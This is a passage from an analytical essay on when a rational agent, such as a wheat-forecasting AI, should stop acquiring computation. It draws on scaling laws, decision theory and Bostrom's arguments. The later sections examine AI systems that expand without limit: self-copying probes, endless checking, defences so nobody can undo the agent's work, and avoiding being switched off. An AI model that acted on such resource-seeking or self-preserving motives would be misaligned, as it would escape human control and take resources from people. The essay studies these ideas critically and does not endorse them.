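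*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, breaks the growth down for the industry as a whole. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Multiplied together, these factors increase *effective* computation about 11-fold a year, which the report rounds down to 10. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 45% of the growth. With the report's higher estimate of sixfold algorithmic progress, the share is 58%, which is closer to Kaplan's description.

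The argument for stopping has a logical gap, because the cost of computation may fall along with the gains. At these rates, better hardware and algorithms together make effective computation about 4.5 times cheaper each year. An agent that waits a year and a half can therefore buy its next tenfold increase for about what it paid for the last one, though on the Hoffmann curve the improvement is 30% smaller. Returns still diminish, but much more slowly than in the table, where each step costs ten times as much as the one before.

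A method that uses computation more efficiently gives an agent less reason to buy hardware, at least for prediction, because it provides some of the improvement that more hardware would have provided. Suppose an agent has $10^{24}$ operations' worth of computation and discovers a method that makes each operation ten times as effective. Its loss falls from 1.911 to 1.845 with no new hardware. Increasing its hardware tenfold would now reduce the loss by only 0.046, compared with 0.066 before the discovery.

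Other improvements have the opposite effect. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model design and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to $10^{19}$ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. In the largest runs, the newer text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and the newer designs by a factor of only 3.7. But Patel and Han caution that the work on designs still mattered, because much of it went into removing obstacles to larger training runs, such as running out of memory or the adjustments made in training exploding or shrinking to nothing. Before such a fix, another thousand chips might be useless to a developer because the larger run would fail. This kind of progress makes the larger run possible, which gives an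 agent a reason to expand just when its returns had seemed to be zero.

Looking for better methods also takes computation, because researchers have to test their ideas. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the progress but still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. An agent whose returns to computation had flattened could therefore still want more machines to look for a method with better returns.

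The search for a new approach may fail. Genewein and colleagues call entirely new approaches nearly impossible to forecast, though they are likely to appear when the old one reaches its ceiling. Data are a more immediate difficulty, because the supply of high-quality text may run out later this decade and models trained on text written by other models can deteriorate. More capable systems might still generate good data through simulations. Patel and Han, who find that data are the main source of savings in computation, think pretraining progress would stall if artificial text proved a poor substitute. They have no particular reason to expect that, but they did not test it.

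Genewein and colleagues leave open whether these frictions will be negligible or severe. They expect runaway growth in any finite system to eventually level off into an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows where it will level off. An agent deciding whether to stop therefore has reason to test a few other methods before treating flat returns as final.

### A small change in loss can matter a lot, or not at all

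Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens don't matter much. Suppose a model writes a computer program of 1,000 tokens, and the program works only if the model gets ten crucial tokens right. If the model gives each of those a probability of 50%, it writes a working program about once in a thousand attempts. If a better model gives them 90% each, it succeeds 35% of the time. Its average loss is only 0.006 lower, because it predicts the other 990 tokens no better. A different model could lower its loss by the same amount by predicting the wording of comments in the code slightly better, and its programs would work no more often.

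So even if predictions improve by less and less, the value of each improvement need not shrink. On a loss curve that flattens smoothly, one small improvement may take the agent from writing useless programs to writing working ones, and the next may have no practical benefit. It's hard to tell in advance which improvements will matter. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news, but his forecast doesn't identify them.

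Ability can also rise while loss stays the same. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about equal, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. This stage comes after pretraining, so pretraining loss doesn't measure its effect.

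Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much of the progress in models that anyone can download happens without better prediction. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores rose about 52% as fast as they did for the best downloadable models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code or on web pages. So about half of the progress would have continued with no improvement in prediction of this kind. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' private models.

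This weakens the inference that an agent has no further use for computation once its predictions stop improving. These models kept benefiting from computation that taught them to do more with what they could already predict. A defender of the inference could reply that solving a problem is also a kind of prediction, since a model has to predict which steps will lead to the answer. That is fair, but those predictions are about the results of the agent's own actions, and a flat loss on other people's text is weak evidence that they have stopped improving.

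### When models think for longer

Developers can also use more computation when running a trained model. A *reasoning model* writes out a chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and a longer chain takes more computation. The research group Epoch AI found that progress on three of its four measures of capability sped up around the time these models appeared. Developers increased both reinforcement learning and thinking time in the same few months, so the finding can't separate their effects. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, which was based on a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, possibly because recent training had not focused on such restricted conditions.

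Longer thinking sometimes makes answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks designed to show this. Some were simple counting questions with distracting details. For example, a model is told that it has an apple and an orange, along with an irrelevant probability about their varieties, and has to say how many fruits it has. As Anthropic's Claude models reasoned longer, the irrelevant details became more likely to distract them. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted the distractions but tended to treat an easy question as a famous puzzle if it was worded like one.

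In another task, closer to the wheat forecaster's job, the models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives, such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study time was the best predictor, and models that reasoned briefly tended to rely on it. When they reasoned longer, some relied more on plausible but less informative facts, and their predictions got worse. Giving the models a few worked examples largely corrected this.

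Gema and colleagues tested models from 2025 on tasks they expected models to fail, so the results don't show that long reasoning is harmful in general. Genewein and colleagues list several recent achievements that took large and expensive AI runs, including a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. A proof is much easier to check than to find, so a system working on one can discard its bad ideas. In the grades task, the models could not check their theories until they received the examples. Returns to longer thinking probably depend a great deal on whether the thinker can detect its mistakes.

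An ideal agent would notice when further thought had stopped helping. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have the information to do this. They trained a small classifier to estimate, from a model's internal activity, whether each provisional answer was correct. The estimates were accurate, yet the models kept reasoning even after their internal activity indicated that they had a correct answer. When the researchers used the estimates to stop the reasoning early, the models used 24% fewer tokens and performed just as well.

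Training can teach a model to act on such signals. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to reward a small model for skipping its reasoning whenever this did not reduce its overall performance. On three sets of mathematics problems, the model's answers became 53% shorter on average, and its accuracy rose by 2.4%. The model learned to save computation because its designers rewarded it for doing so. Before this training, it had no incentive to limit its reasoning and used far more than it needed.

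## When a rational agent should stop adding computation

An agent that nobody rewards for saving computation has to work out for itself when more thinking is worth the computation it uses. Decision theorists answered this question for gathering data before they answered it for thinking, and they started with the case where gathering data takes no resources.

### The value of free information

Suppose the wheat forecaster's government must decide in spring whether to order grain from abroad. The order costs 20 million dollars. If the harvest is poor and nobody has ordered grain, the shortage costs 100 million. The forecaster puts the chance of a poor harvest at 30%, so going without the order has an expected cost of 30 million, and the government should order. (These numbers are invented, like those in the other worked examples below.)

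Now someone offers a free satellite survey, which is equally likely to move the chance of a poor harvest to 10% or to 50%. At 10%, the government skips the order and expects to lose 10 million. At 50%, it places the order and pays 20 million. Its expected cost averages 15 million instead of 20 million, so the survey's *value of information* is 5 million. The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by deciding with a piece of information than without it. A perfect forecast would be worth 14 million, because the government would pay for grain only in the 30% of cases where it needs it.

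A weaker survey might move the chance to 25% or 35%. Ordering is the better choice whenever the chance is above 20%, so the government would order either way. The survey makes the forecast more accurate and is worth nothing to the government. (The forecaster, which wants accuracy for its own sake, would still take it.)

In 1967 I. J. Good, who also proposed the intelligence explosion, proved in a three-page note that free information never lowers expected utility. Let $e_k$ be the possible results of an observation and $a$ the actions open to the agent. Then

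$$\sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_a E[U(a)\mid e_k]\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_k P(e_k)\,E[U(a)\mid e_k].$$

On the left, the agent looks first and picks the best action for each result. On the right, it has to pick one action for all of them. The agent that looks can copy the one that doesn't by doing the same thing whatever it sees, so it can't expect to do worse. It expects to do better if the best action depends on the result. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the agent that looks to a government that sets the best tax rules for each state instead of one set for the whole country. The idea is older than Good's note. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds versions of it in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Hosiasson and Leonard Savage's 1954 book on statistics.

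The theorem is about expectations, so the survey can still mislead the government in a particular year.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms shows in *The Value of Knowledge* that the theorem also covers thinking that brings in no new evidence, as long as the agent trusts the estimates it will reach. If the forecaster learned today that an hour of calculation would leave its estimate at 40%, it would have to move to 40% at once. An agent whose estimates drifted at random would fail this condition, because it would learn nothing about the harvest from knowing where they would end up. If computation took no time or other resources, an agent that met the condition would never have a reason to refuse it, however little it improved the agent's predictions.

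### When free information does harm

Good's proof assumes that looking doesn't change the thing the agent looks at. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. Pruss (2026) makes the assumption precise. For a coin that has already landed, it requires that, given that the coin shows heads, a bet on heads pays the same whether or not the agent looked. Requiring each bet to have the same expected utility whether or not the agent looks would be too strong. Even with this coin, an agent that bets on heads after looking almost certainly wins, while an agent that bets on heads without looking wins half the time.

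Good also assumes that the agent knows it will draw the right conclusions and act on them. Skyrms gives two counterexamples, a prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to reverse everything he learns and a compulsive loser who understands the evidence and then picks the worst option. The reasoning models that predicted students' grades are real systems that come close to these cases. Their predictions got worse as they reasoned longer, so they would have done better without the extra thinking time, even if it had used no resources.

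Other exceptions are more contested. *Evidential decision theory* ranks an action by how good it would be to learn that one had chosen it. Suppose an agent can take a closed box alone, or take both the box and a visible thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the box only if it predicted that the agent would take the box alone. An evidential agent leaves the thousand, since doing so is evidence that the million is there. Skyrms points out that it would also refuse a free look inside the box, because after looking it would take the thousand whatever it saw, and taking the thousand is evidence that the million is not there.

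Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample is a clock with one hand, sixty possible positions and no markings. A glance narrows the hand down to three neighbouring positions. With or without looking, a person can buy a bet on odd or even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so the person who looks bets on even and loses. This happens wherever the hand is, so it is better not to look. The example depends on the disputed claim that people can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is. *Can free evidence be bad?* finds a further exception in agents whose beliefs are too imprecise to be represented by a single probability.

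For a machine deciding how long to think, the assumption about its own future reasoning is probably the most worrying. The clock and closed-box cases arise only in unusual circumstances, but a system that sometimes abandons a good answer after more reasoning is an ordinary engineering problem.

### Paying to think

Thinking normally uses time or other resources. The *value of computation* is how much better an agent expects to do by thinking further before it acts, and the agent should keep thinking while this gain outweighs the resources that further thinking would use. Russell and Wefald developed the idea in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), building on earlier work on the value of information. Many papers, including *Learning to select computations* (2017), use the same term for the net gain, after subtracting the value of the resources used. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language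 Models* (2024) applies the rule to language models. Its motivating example compares a driver who must react quickly to an obstacle with someone choosing a retirement investment, who should think it over.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, state the rule exactly. An agent chooses among several options and can run simulations first, at a cost of $c$ each. After $N$ simulations, let $\mu_i$ be the expected utility of option $i$ given the results so far. The agent should follow whatever policy makes

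$$E\big[\max_i \mu_i - cN\big]$$

as large as possible. It stops when no way of continuing would improve its choice by more than it costs.

The last premise of the argument for stopping is that a rational agent stops when the benefit of one more unit of computation is worth less than the resources it uses. That rule is often wrong. Suppose a government will order grain unless the chance of a poor harvest falls below 20%. One simulation would move the chance from 30% to 25% or 35%, which would not change the decision. But several favourable results in a row could take the chance below 20% and save the cost of the order. An agent that looks only one step ahead would stop before running any simulations. Hay and colleagues prove that such an agent never continues when an ideal agent would stop, but it often stops too early. Its decision to stop is sure to be right if one more step would not be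 worth taking at any point it could still reach.

Hay and colleagues also prove that, whatever the shape of the returns, the expected number of simulations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by $c$. Perfect information about the harvest is worth 14 million dollars, so if a simulation costs 100,000 dollars, the government should expect to run at most 140. This supports the argument for stopping, at least for an agent that faces one decision with finite stakes and a fixed cost per computation. But the limit rises without bound as the cost falls towards zero.

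The limit applies to the average across runs, so a single run can exceed it. Suppose one option is known to succeed half the time, while the other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time. Simulated successes and failures of the second option cancel out, so after ten of each the agent knows as much as it did at the start. The computation already used can't be recovered, so if simulating was worthwhile at first, it is worthwhile again. An unlucky agent can therefore follow the best possible policy and still use more computation on a decision than the decision was worth. Someone who saw only the total computation might wrongly conclude that the agent should have followed a different stopping rule.

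No real agent can follow the rule perfectly, because working out the best sequence of computations is itself a computation, and usually a much harder one than the original problem. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the optimal sequence is intractable, but that some reasoning about which computations to run is still better than none. Agents will therefore use approximations, such as looking one step ahead, and will sometimes stop too early or too late.

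### Two curves and one price cut

How much computation the rule recommends depends on how quickly the cost of the agent's errors shrinks. Let the stake be $S = 1{,}000{,}000$ dollars and let $c$ be the price of a unit of computation. Suppose that after $C$ units the remaining errors cost the agent $S\,C^{-1/2}$, as they would if the cost were proportional to the error in an average. The total bill is

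$$\frac{S}{\sqrt{C}} + cC.$$

It is lowest where its slope is zero, so $c = \tfrac{1}{2}S\,C^{-3/2}$, which gives

$$C^* = \left(\frac{S}{2c}\right)^{2/3}.$$

At a dollar per unit, the agent should buy about 6,300 units. At a tenth of a cent, it should buy about 630,000.

Suppose instead that each unit removes a tenth of the remaining cost of errors, so that after $n$ units the errors cost $S \times 0.9^n$. The next unit saves $0.1 \times S \times 0.9^n$, and the agent buys it if that is more than $c$.

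| Price per unit | Best amount if errors cost $S\,C^{-1/2}$ | Best amount if errors cost $S \times 0.9^n$ |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 6,300 | 110 |
| 10 cents | 29,200 | 132 |
| 1 cent | 136,000 | 153 |
| 0.1 cents | 630,000 | 175 |

Cutting the price a thousandfold multiplies demand by a hundred on one curve and adds 65 units on the other. Only the ratio of $S$ to $c$ matters, so raising the stakes a thousandfold has the same effect.

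Both curves look flat long before the agent stops. On the square-root curve, the last unit the agent buys saves one millionth of the stake when units cost a dollar each, and one billionth when they cost a tenth of a cent. Adding a constant irreducible loss to either curve would not change the stopping point, because the slope would stay the same.

If the money an agent loses to errors falls as a power of its computation, a slower fall makes its demand for computation respond more strongly to price. When errors cost $S\,C^{-b}$ at an amount of computation $C$, the best amount grows in proportion to $(1/c)^{1/(1+b)}$, where $c$ is the price per unit. With $b = 0.154$, as in the Hoffmann scaling law, a thousandfold price cut would multiply demand by about 400, if money lost were proportional to removable loss.

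An agent can buy more units of computation without using more of the world's resources. On the square-root curve, it spends 6,300 dollars at the high price and 630 at the low one. If the price fell because each unit now needs a thousandth of the energy, the agent uses a tenth as much energy as before, but if it fell because energy became a thousand times cheaper, the agent uses a hundred times as much.

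### Why demand can grow so slowly

The error in an average follows the square-root rule, but the chance of a wrong decision can fall much faster, because many decisions don't depend on the exact size of the error. Suppose the average yield is either 5 or 7 tonnes per hectare, and the government needs to know only which. It weighs the crop from some random fields, where a single field typically differs from the average by 2 tonnes, and checks whether the sample average is above 6. With 16 fields, the typical error is 0.5 tonnes and the chance of landing on the wrong side of 6 is about 2.3%. With 64 fields, the typical error is 0.25 tonnes and the chance is about 0.003%. Quadrupling the number of fields halves the typical error but makes a wrong decision about 700 times less likely.

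Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, prove a general result of this kind. They assume that the world can be in finitely many states and that the agent has finitely many actions, with one clearly best in each state. It buys independent signals in a single batch, at a constant price $p$ that is low compared with the stakes. As the number of signals $n$ grows, the gap between the agent's expected payoff and the payoff with perfect information approaches

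$$k\,\frac{\rho^{\,n}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The constant $k$ depends on the agent's goals and prior beliefs as well as on the signal. The number $\rho$ depends only on the signal. It lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for better signals. In the wheat example it is about 0.88. Apart from the square root, the formula is the same as the second curve in the table, with 0.88 in place of 0.9.

The value of one more signal shrinks at the same exponential rate. The agent buys until that value falls to the price, and taking logarithms gives its demand as roughly

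$$n \approx \frac{\ln p}{\ln \rho}.$$

Each signal multiplies the remaining gap by about $\rho$. When the price falls a thousandfold, the agent therefore needs only enough extra signals to shrink the gap a thousandfold, which is a little over 50 more fields in the wheat example. At low enough prices, an agent with better signals wants fewer of them.

Moscarini and Smith show that when there are more than two possible states, the pair hardest to tell apart eventually determines demand, whatever the agent's goals and prior beliefs. If the yield could also be 7.2 tonnes, and that called for a different action, the agent would use nearly all of the later fields to tell 7 tonnes from 7.2. The value of $\rho$ would rise to about 0.999, and although demand grows only logarithmically as the price falls, a thousandfold price cut would then add more than 5,000 fields.

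The logarithm also depends on the agent having a short list of actions. If the government has to decide how many tonnes to import, every forecast error causes some loss. If that loss grows with the square of the error, it falls in proportion to $1/n$, and a thousandfold price cut multiplies the number of fields by about 32. Only the decision differs between the two cases, so we can't infer an agent's demand for computation from its prediction curve without knowing what it does with the predictions.

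Moscarini and Smith contrast their result with a 1986 result by Enno Mammen, who asked how much any decision-maker could gain from one more observation. If payoffs are confined to a fixed range, the maximum gain shrinks only in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the sample size. This is a worst case, in which a different decision-maker gains the most at each sample size. But it suggests that an agent gathering knowledge for decisions it can't yet foresee has more reason to continue than an agent with one question to settle.

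### When the first units are worthless

Moscarini and Smith's result covers large amounts of information. For small amounts, returns can increase instead of diminishing. In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. As Chade and Schlee (2001) explain in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, free information is never harmful in this setting, so its marginal value must later rise above zero unless the information is useless in any quantity. Returns therefore increase over some range.

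This is because the agent already takes the best action for its present beliefs. A faint signal changes that action only slightly, and when the expected payoff varies smoothly with the action, a small change near the best action hardly affects it. Suppose again that the government is choosing how many tonnes to import and that its losses grow with the square of its error. A straight-line forecast from a signal that has a correlation of $r$ with the harvest removes a share $r^2$ of the expected loss. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.1 removes 1% of the original expected loss, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 removes 19%.

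An agent in this position would buy no information until the price fell far enough, and then it would buy a lot at once. Before then, an observer could mistakenly think the agent already had all the information it wanted.

Radner and Stiglitz assume that there are finitely many states and signals, that the signals improve smoothly from a starting point of no information, and that the agent's best action also changes smoothly. These assumptions can fail, though they look mild. If the government is exactly indifferent between ordering grain and not ordering it, even a faint signal has value because it decides the choice. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* replaces these assumptions with a condition on the information alone. Where it holds, the first small amount of information is worth nothing to any agent, whatever its goals. Chade and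 Schlee conclude that their own sufficient conditions are strong, but that increasing returns are hard to rule out in a general model. In one of their examples, the value of information rises at an increasing rate however large the sample.

Whitmeyer (2024) replies in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that the result depends on how one measures information. If we measure it by how far it is expected to move the agent's beliefs, and let the agent choose the most useful information of each size, then the first small amount is always worth something and each further amount is worth no more than the last. The proof relies on mixtures, such as a 1% chance of a complete answer, which counts as a small amount of information and is worth 1% as much as the complete answer. If the agent instead gets the least useful information of each size, the first small amount is almost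 always worthless.

Whitmeyer's point is sound, but an agent deciding whether to expand buys chips and electricity, so the relevant curve relates its payoff to those inputs. The agent usually can't buy hardware that gives it a 1% chance of finishing a calculation. A model too small for a task may not help with it at all, so the curve probably often starts flat in practice.

### From accuracy to payoff

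Some writers on internet forums have argued that each gain in accuracy is worth less than the last, even when accuracy improves at a steady pace. Raising accuracy from 50% to 75% halves the errors, and so does raising it from 75% to 87.5%. These are equal steps by one common measure, but the first prevents 25 errors per hundred predictions and the second prevents 12.5. Similarly, for an insurer selling million-dollar policies, reducing the uncertainty about a customer from 10% to 1% is worth up to $90,000, the next tenfold reduction $9,000, and the one after that $900.

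Others replied that accuracy also determines how long a chain of reasoning an agent can trust. Take a plan of 1,000 steps that fails if any one of them fails:

| Reliability per step | Expected loss on one million-dollar policy | Chance that a 1,000-step plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $100,000 | practically zero |
| 99% | $10,000 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | $1,000 | 37% |
| 99.99% | $100 | 90% |
| 99.999% | $10 | 99% |

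In a 1,000-step plan that fails if any step is wrong, raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.9% removes nine errors per thousand steps and raises the chance of success by 37 percentage points. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% removes only nine errors per ten thousand steps but adds 54 points. Improving from 50% to 75% to 87.5% would be useless here, since at 87.5% the plan would succeed about once in $10^{58}$ attempts.

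The two sides describe different payoffs. In a single bet with a fixed stake, the agent can never save more than the stake, so each halving of the error is worth half as much as the last. In a long plan, as accuracy per step improves, the payoff is flat at first, then rises steeply, then flattens again as success becomes nearly certain. If the plan is ten times as long, the steep rise comes at a higher accuracy. Even at 99.99% accuracy per step, a 10,000-step plan succeeds only 37% of the time. If longer plans are worth proportionally more, each tenfold cut in errors lets the agent take on plans worth ten times as much, so its returns don't diminish.

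The reply assumes that errors are independent and can't be fixed. People complete long projects with far less than 99.9% reliability per step because they notice and correct their mistakes. An agent that can check its work gets much of the benefit of higher accuracy by doing the same, so it has less reason to acquire more computation to improve each step, though it still needs some for checking.

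### Flat returns and the reason to test

An agent can have good reason to stop while its returns are still increasing. If the chance of a poor harvest is already down to 1%, and no affordable number of simulations could bring it back above 20%, the government should run none, even if each would improve the forecast by more than the one before. Flat returns alone aren't a reason to stop. They may start to rise with more computation, or computation may be so cheap that a gain worth a billionth of the stake still covers its price.

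Often the agent won't know which part of the curve it is on. Suppose its returns have gone flat, and it sees a 10% chance that another 20,000 dollars of computation would bring a gain of 70,000. Expanding straight away has an expected gain of 7,000 for a cost of 20,000, so it shouldn't do that. But if a pilot costing 1,000 dollars would show whether the gain is there, the agent need only spend the 20,000 when it is. The pilot's expected net value is

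$$0.1 \times (70{,}000 - 20{,}000) - 1{,}000 = 4{,}000 \text{ dollars},$$

so the agent should run it. The pilot has to be large enough to get past the flat start, or it will find nothing whether or not the gain exists.

A disappointing but inconclusive pilot lowers the agent's estimate of the chance that the gain exists. Once the estimate falls below 2%, another pilot isn't worth its $1,000 price, and the agent should also stop testing, at least until tests get cheaper or a new discovery raises the estimate.

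## Reasons to keep acquiring resources after prediction levels off

When the wheat forecaster gives up on another pilot, it has learned only that more computation probably won't improve its harvest forecasts enough to cover the price. It may still want the machines, or the energy that runs them, for something else. It may also want to predict something that gets harder as other agents improve, such as a rival forecaster's next move.

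### Uses besides prediction

Bostrom argued in 2012 that a superintelligence without rivals would not settle for just enough computation to run its own mind. He notes that the value of a resource depends on what its owner can make with it. Uranium, for example, was of little use to a medieval farmer. An agent with mature technology could use extra matter and energy to run its mind faster or for longer, create more minds and whole simulated civilizations, store backups, and build defences. Bostrom thinks such projects could easily use up more than one planet.

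The returns on some of these uses diminish much faster than on others. If each site independently has a 1% chance of burning down this year, a forecaster that keeps its records at one site has a 1% chance of losing them. With two sites the chance is 0.01%, and with three it is 0.0001%, so the third site adds a hundredth as much protection as the second. Speed matters a lot if the government needs the forecast in a week and the calculation takes a month, but once the forecast arrives on time, extra speed is worth little. The returns on copies may not diminish at all, because an agent whose final goal is to produce as many of something as possible, whether lives or paperclips, can gain as much from its millionth factory as from its first.

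So for an agent that cares only about an accurate forecast, the benefits of most uses on Bostrom's list also level off. But he also expects expansion to eventually take almost no effort, so his reply doesn't depend on those uses staying valuable.

### Expansion at almost no cost

A von Neumann probe is a hypothetical spacecraft that repairs itself and builds copies of itself from the material it finds. An agent that could make one would need to launch only one. If the number of probes doubled every century, there would be about a trillion after 4,000 years. Later the speed of light would slow the growth, because the probes would find new matter only at the surface of a sphere, whose area grows with the square of its radius.

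If an agent can acquire another star system with almost no effort, even a tiny gain is enough reason to do so. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet would still have reason to harvest the rest of the cosmos, because it could use the surplus to calculate slightly better ways of arranging the planet and to defend it slightly more securely. The returns might decline steeply, but the agent could keep acquiring resources indefinitely as long as the effort required kept declining too.

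One might expect an agent that cares less about the distant future to stop eventually. In a footnote, Bostrom argues that exponential discounting, which reduces the value of future gains by a fixed percentage each year, need not have this effect. Suppose the agent discounts at a rate $r$. A probe launched at time $t$ costs $c$ and, after a journey of length $d$, delivers resources worth $v$. Today, the agent values that launch at

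$$e^{-rt}\left(v e^{-rd} - c\right).$$

As $t$ grows, the factor outside the brackets shrinks towards zero but stays positive. Discounting reduces the weight of both the resources a distant launch uses and the benefit it brings. If the first launch was worthwhile, an identical one 100 million years later is too.

The argument is correct for identical launches, but later launches may differ. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a probe's findings keep about 90% of their value after a ten-year trip to a neighbouring star. After a 2.5-million-year trip to the nearest large galaxy, their value is multiplied by $e^{-25{,}000}$, which is effectively zero. An agent with this discount rate might fill its own galaxy and then stop. The value $v$ could also fall as the agent runs out of uses for its resources. Even an agent that never chose to stop would eventually have to, because the accelerating expansion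 of the universe carries remote regions permanently out of reach.

Bostrom exempts several kinds of agent from his conclusion. Expansion may not be worth the investment for agents that lack the technology to do it cheaply, or for those competing with others of similar power. A latecomer may also find that its rivals have already taken everything within reach. The wheat forecaster, which pays the market price for its data centres, belongs to the first group, as does every AI system today. Bostrom's reply therefore applies to far more advanced agents, and it doesn't show that a present-day system would keep buying chips after its forecasts stopped improving.

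Probes that take few resources to launch may still have other drawbacks. Bostrom notes that even an agent without rivals might choose not to develop a technology, for example because it has made a binding promise not to or fears that the technology would threaten its own stability. A reader of *Prediction*, the post that expects an uncontrollable AI to cover the Earth in computers, similarly worried that the more machinery an agent has, the more likely some part is to malfunction and revolt. The post's author replied that the agent could double-check everything and build in spare capacity, which would take still more computation. That works only if the checks catch errors faster than expansion creates them, which seems hard to ensure for a probe that copies itself for a million years, many light years from its maker.

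### Thirty-two paperclips

An agent might keep acquiring resources even if a finite amount could completely fulfil its goal. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it could keep acquiring resources for more checks. Each check would help much less than the last, but the agent would continue as long as no alternative had a higher expected utility.

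That condition matters more than the number of paperclips. Suppose the agent assigns a value of 1 to having the 32 clips and 0 to anything else, and starts with a 0.1% chance that something is wrong. Each check finds and fixes nine tenths of any remaining errors. The first check is worth 0.0009, the second 0.00009, and so on. If each check uses resources worth a millionth as much as the goal, the agent runs three checks and stops. If the resources are worth a trillionth as much, it runs nine. The agent would keep checking forever only if checks used nothing of value, or if the value of what they used kept falling as fast as the benefit.

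An agent with only one goal has no other use for its resources, so its only reason to stop acquiring more would be danger to the clips. Building a larger testing laboratory might start a fire or provoke people into switching the agent off. If those risks exceed the remaining doubt, the agent does better to leave the clips alone. An agent with other goals also has reason to stop, because it could use the same resources for them.

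The calculation also assumes that each check is independent. If the agent keeps counting the clips with the same faulty camera, repetition won't remove the camera's error. The agent would need a new kind of test, and then perhaps a way to rule out that someone had tampered with its memory. Some of these doubts might shrink so slowly that the agent would want a lot of computation to settle them. A satiable goal therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent stops early, but a small, reliable penalty for continuing makes an early stop much more likely.

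### One insatiable goal in a bundle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, doubt that an AI would have only goals that can be fully satisfied. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, a supplement on the book's website, they compare a person's desire for oxygen with a desire to make the world better. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air don't stockpile it. The desire to make the world better is never fully satisfied, so a person who has both desires always has a use for more resources.

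The same reasoning applies to an AI system with many goals, which will keep acquiring resources if even one of them can't be fully satisfied. Suppose training leaves the wheat forecaster with goals of forecasting the harvest to within 1% and answering every question within a minute, plus a faint desire to own as many satellite images as possible. Once it has met the first two goals, it puts any surplus resources into collecting images. Training tends to produce complicated goals, so Yudkowsky and Soares think at least one of them would probably be hard or impossible to satisfy.

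An apparently satisfied agent might still use up any surplus resources for two reasons. It might never be certain that it has achieved its goal, or it might want to defend something until the end of time. An AI that wanted only to paint a particular car red could spend energy becoming more certain that the car was red, then build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue. For an agent with such a goal, even the slight chance that aliens will arrive in millions of years is a reason to gather matter now.

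The bundle argument shows that the agent would always accept more resources as a gift, but not that it would pay for them. If another satellite image is worth a thousandth of a cent to the forecaster and costs a cent to store, the forecaster stops buying images even though it would like more. A bundle can also contain goals that count against expansion, such as keeping promises or leaving other people's property alone, and these may outweigh a faint desire for images whatever the images cost. The argument is therefore strong for an agent with nearly free resources and no such goals, but it doesn't establish how much an agent that has to pay would acquire.

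### Rivals

An agent whose weather forecasts have stopped improving could still want more computation to anticipate its competitors or to act before they do. Unlike a storm, a competitor can respond to being predicted. A grain trader, for example, may change an order after guessing that other traders expect it. The limit on how well an agent can predict a rival therefore depends partly on how much computation the rival has.

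Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, explains why returns in a contest need not diminish. Each side's success depends on being better than its opponent, and the opponent keeps taking back whatever that side has just won. But in a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, the effort leaves nobody better off. Grace imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing equally brilliant AI defence lawyers and reaching the same verdicts as before.

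A simple model shows how this affects the demand for computation. Two grain traders compete for a profit of $S$, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of their combined computation. A trader that buys $x$ units at a price of $c$, while the other has $y$, expects to make

$$S\,\frac{x}{x+y} - cx.$$

Its best choice is $x = \sqrt{Sy/c} - y$, or zero if that is negative. When both traders follow this rule, each buys $S/(4c)$ units. If the stake is a million dollars and a unit costs a dollar, each buys 250,000 units. If the price falls to a tenth of a cent, each buys 250 million, still spends 250,000 dollars, and still wins half the time. By contrast, the same price cut barely raised demand when each unit removed a tenth of a forecaster's remaining error. Rivalry can therefore keep demand growing as the price falls, even when forecasting nature would not.

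The model also supports Bostrom's exemption for latecomers. If one trader already owns a million units when the price is a dollar, the other does best by buying none.

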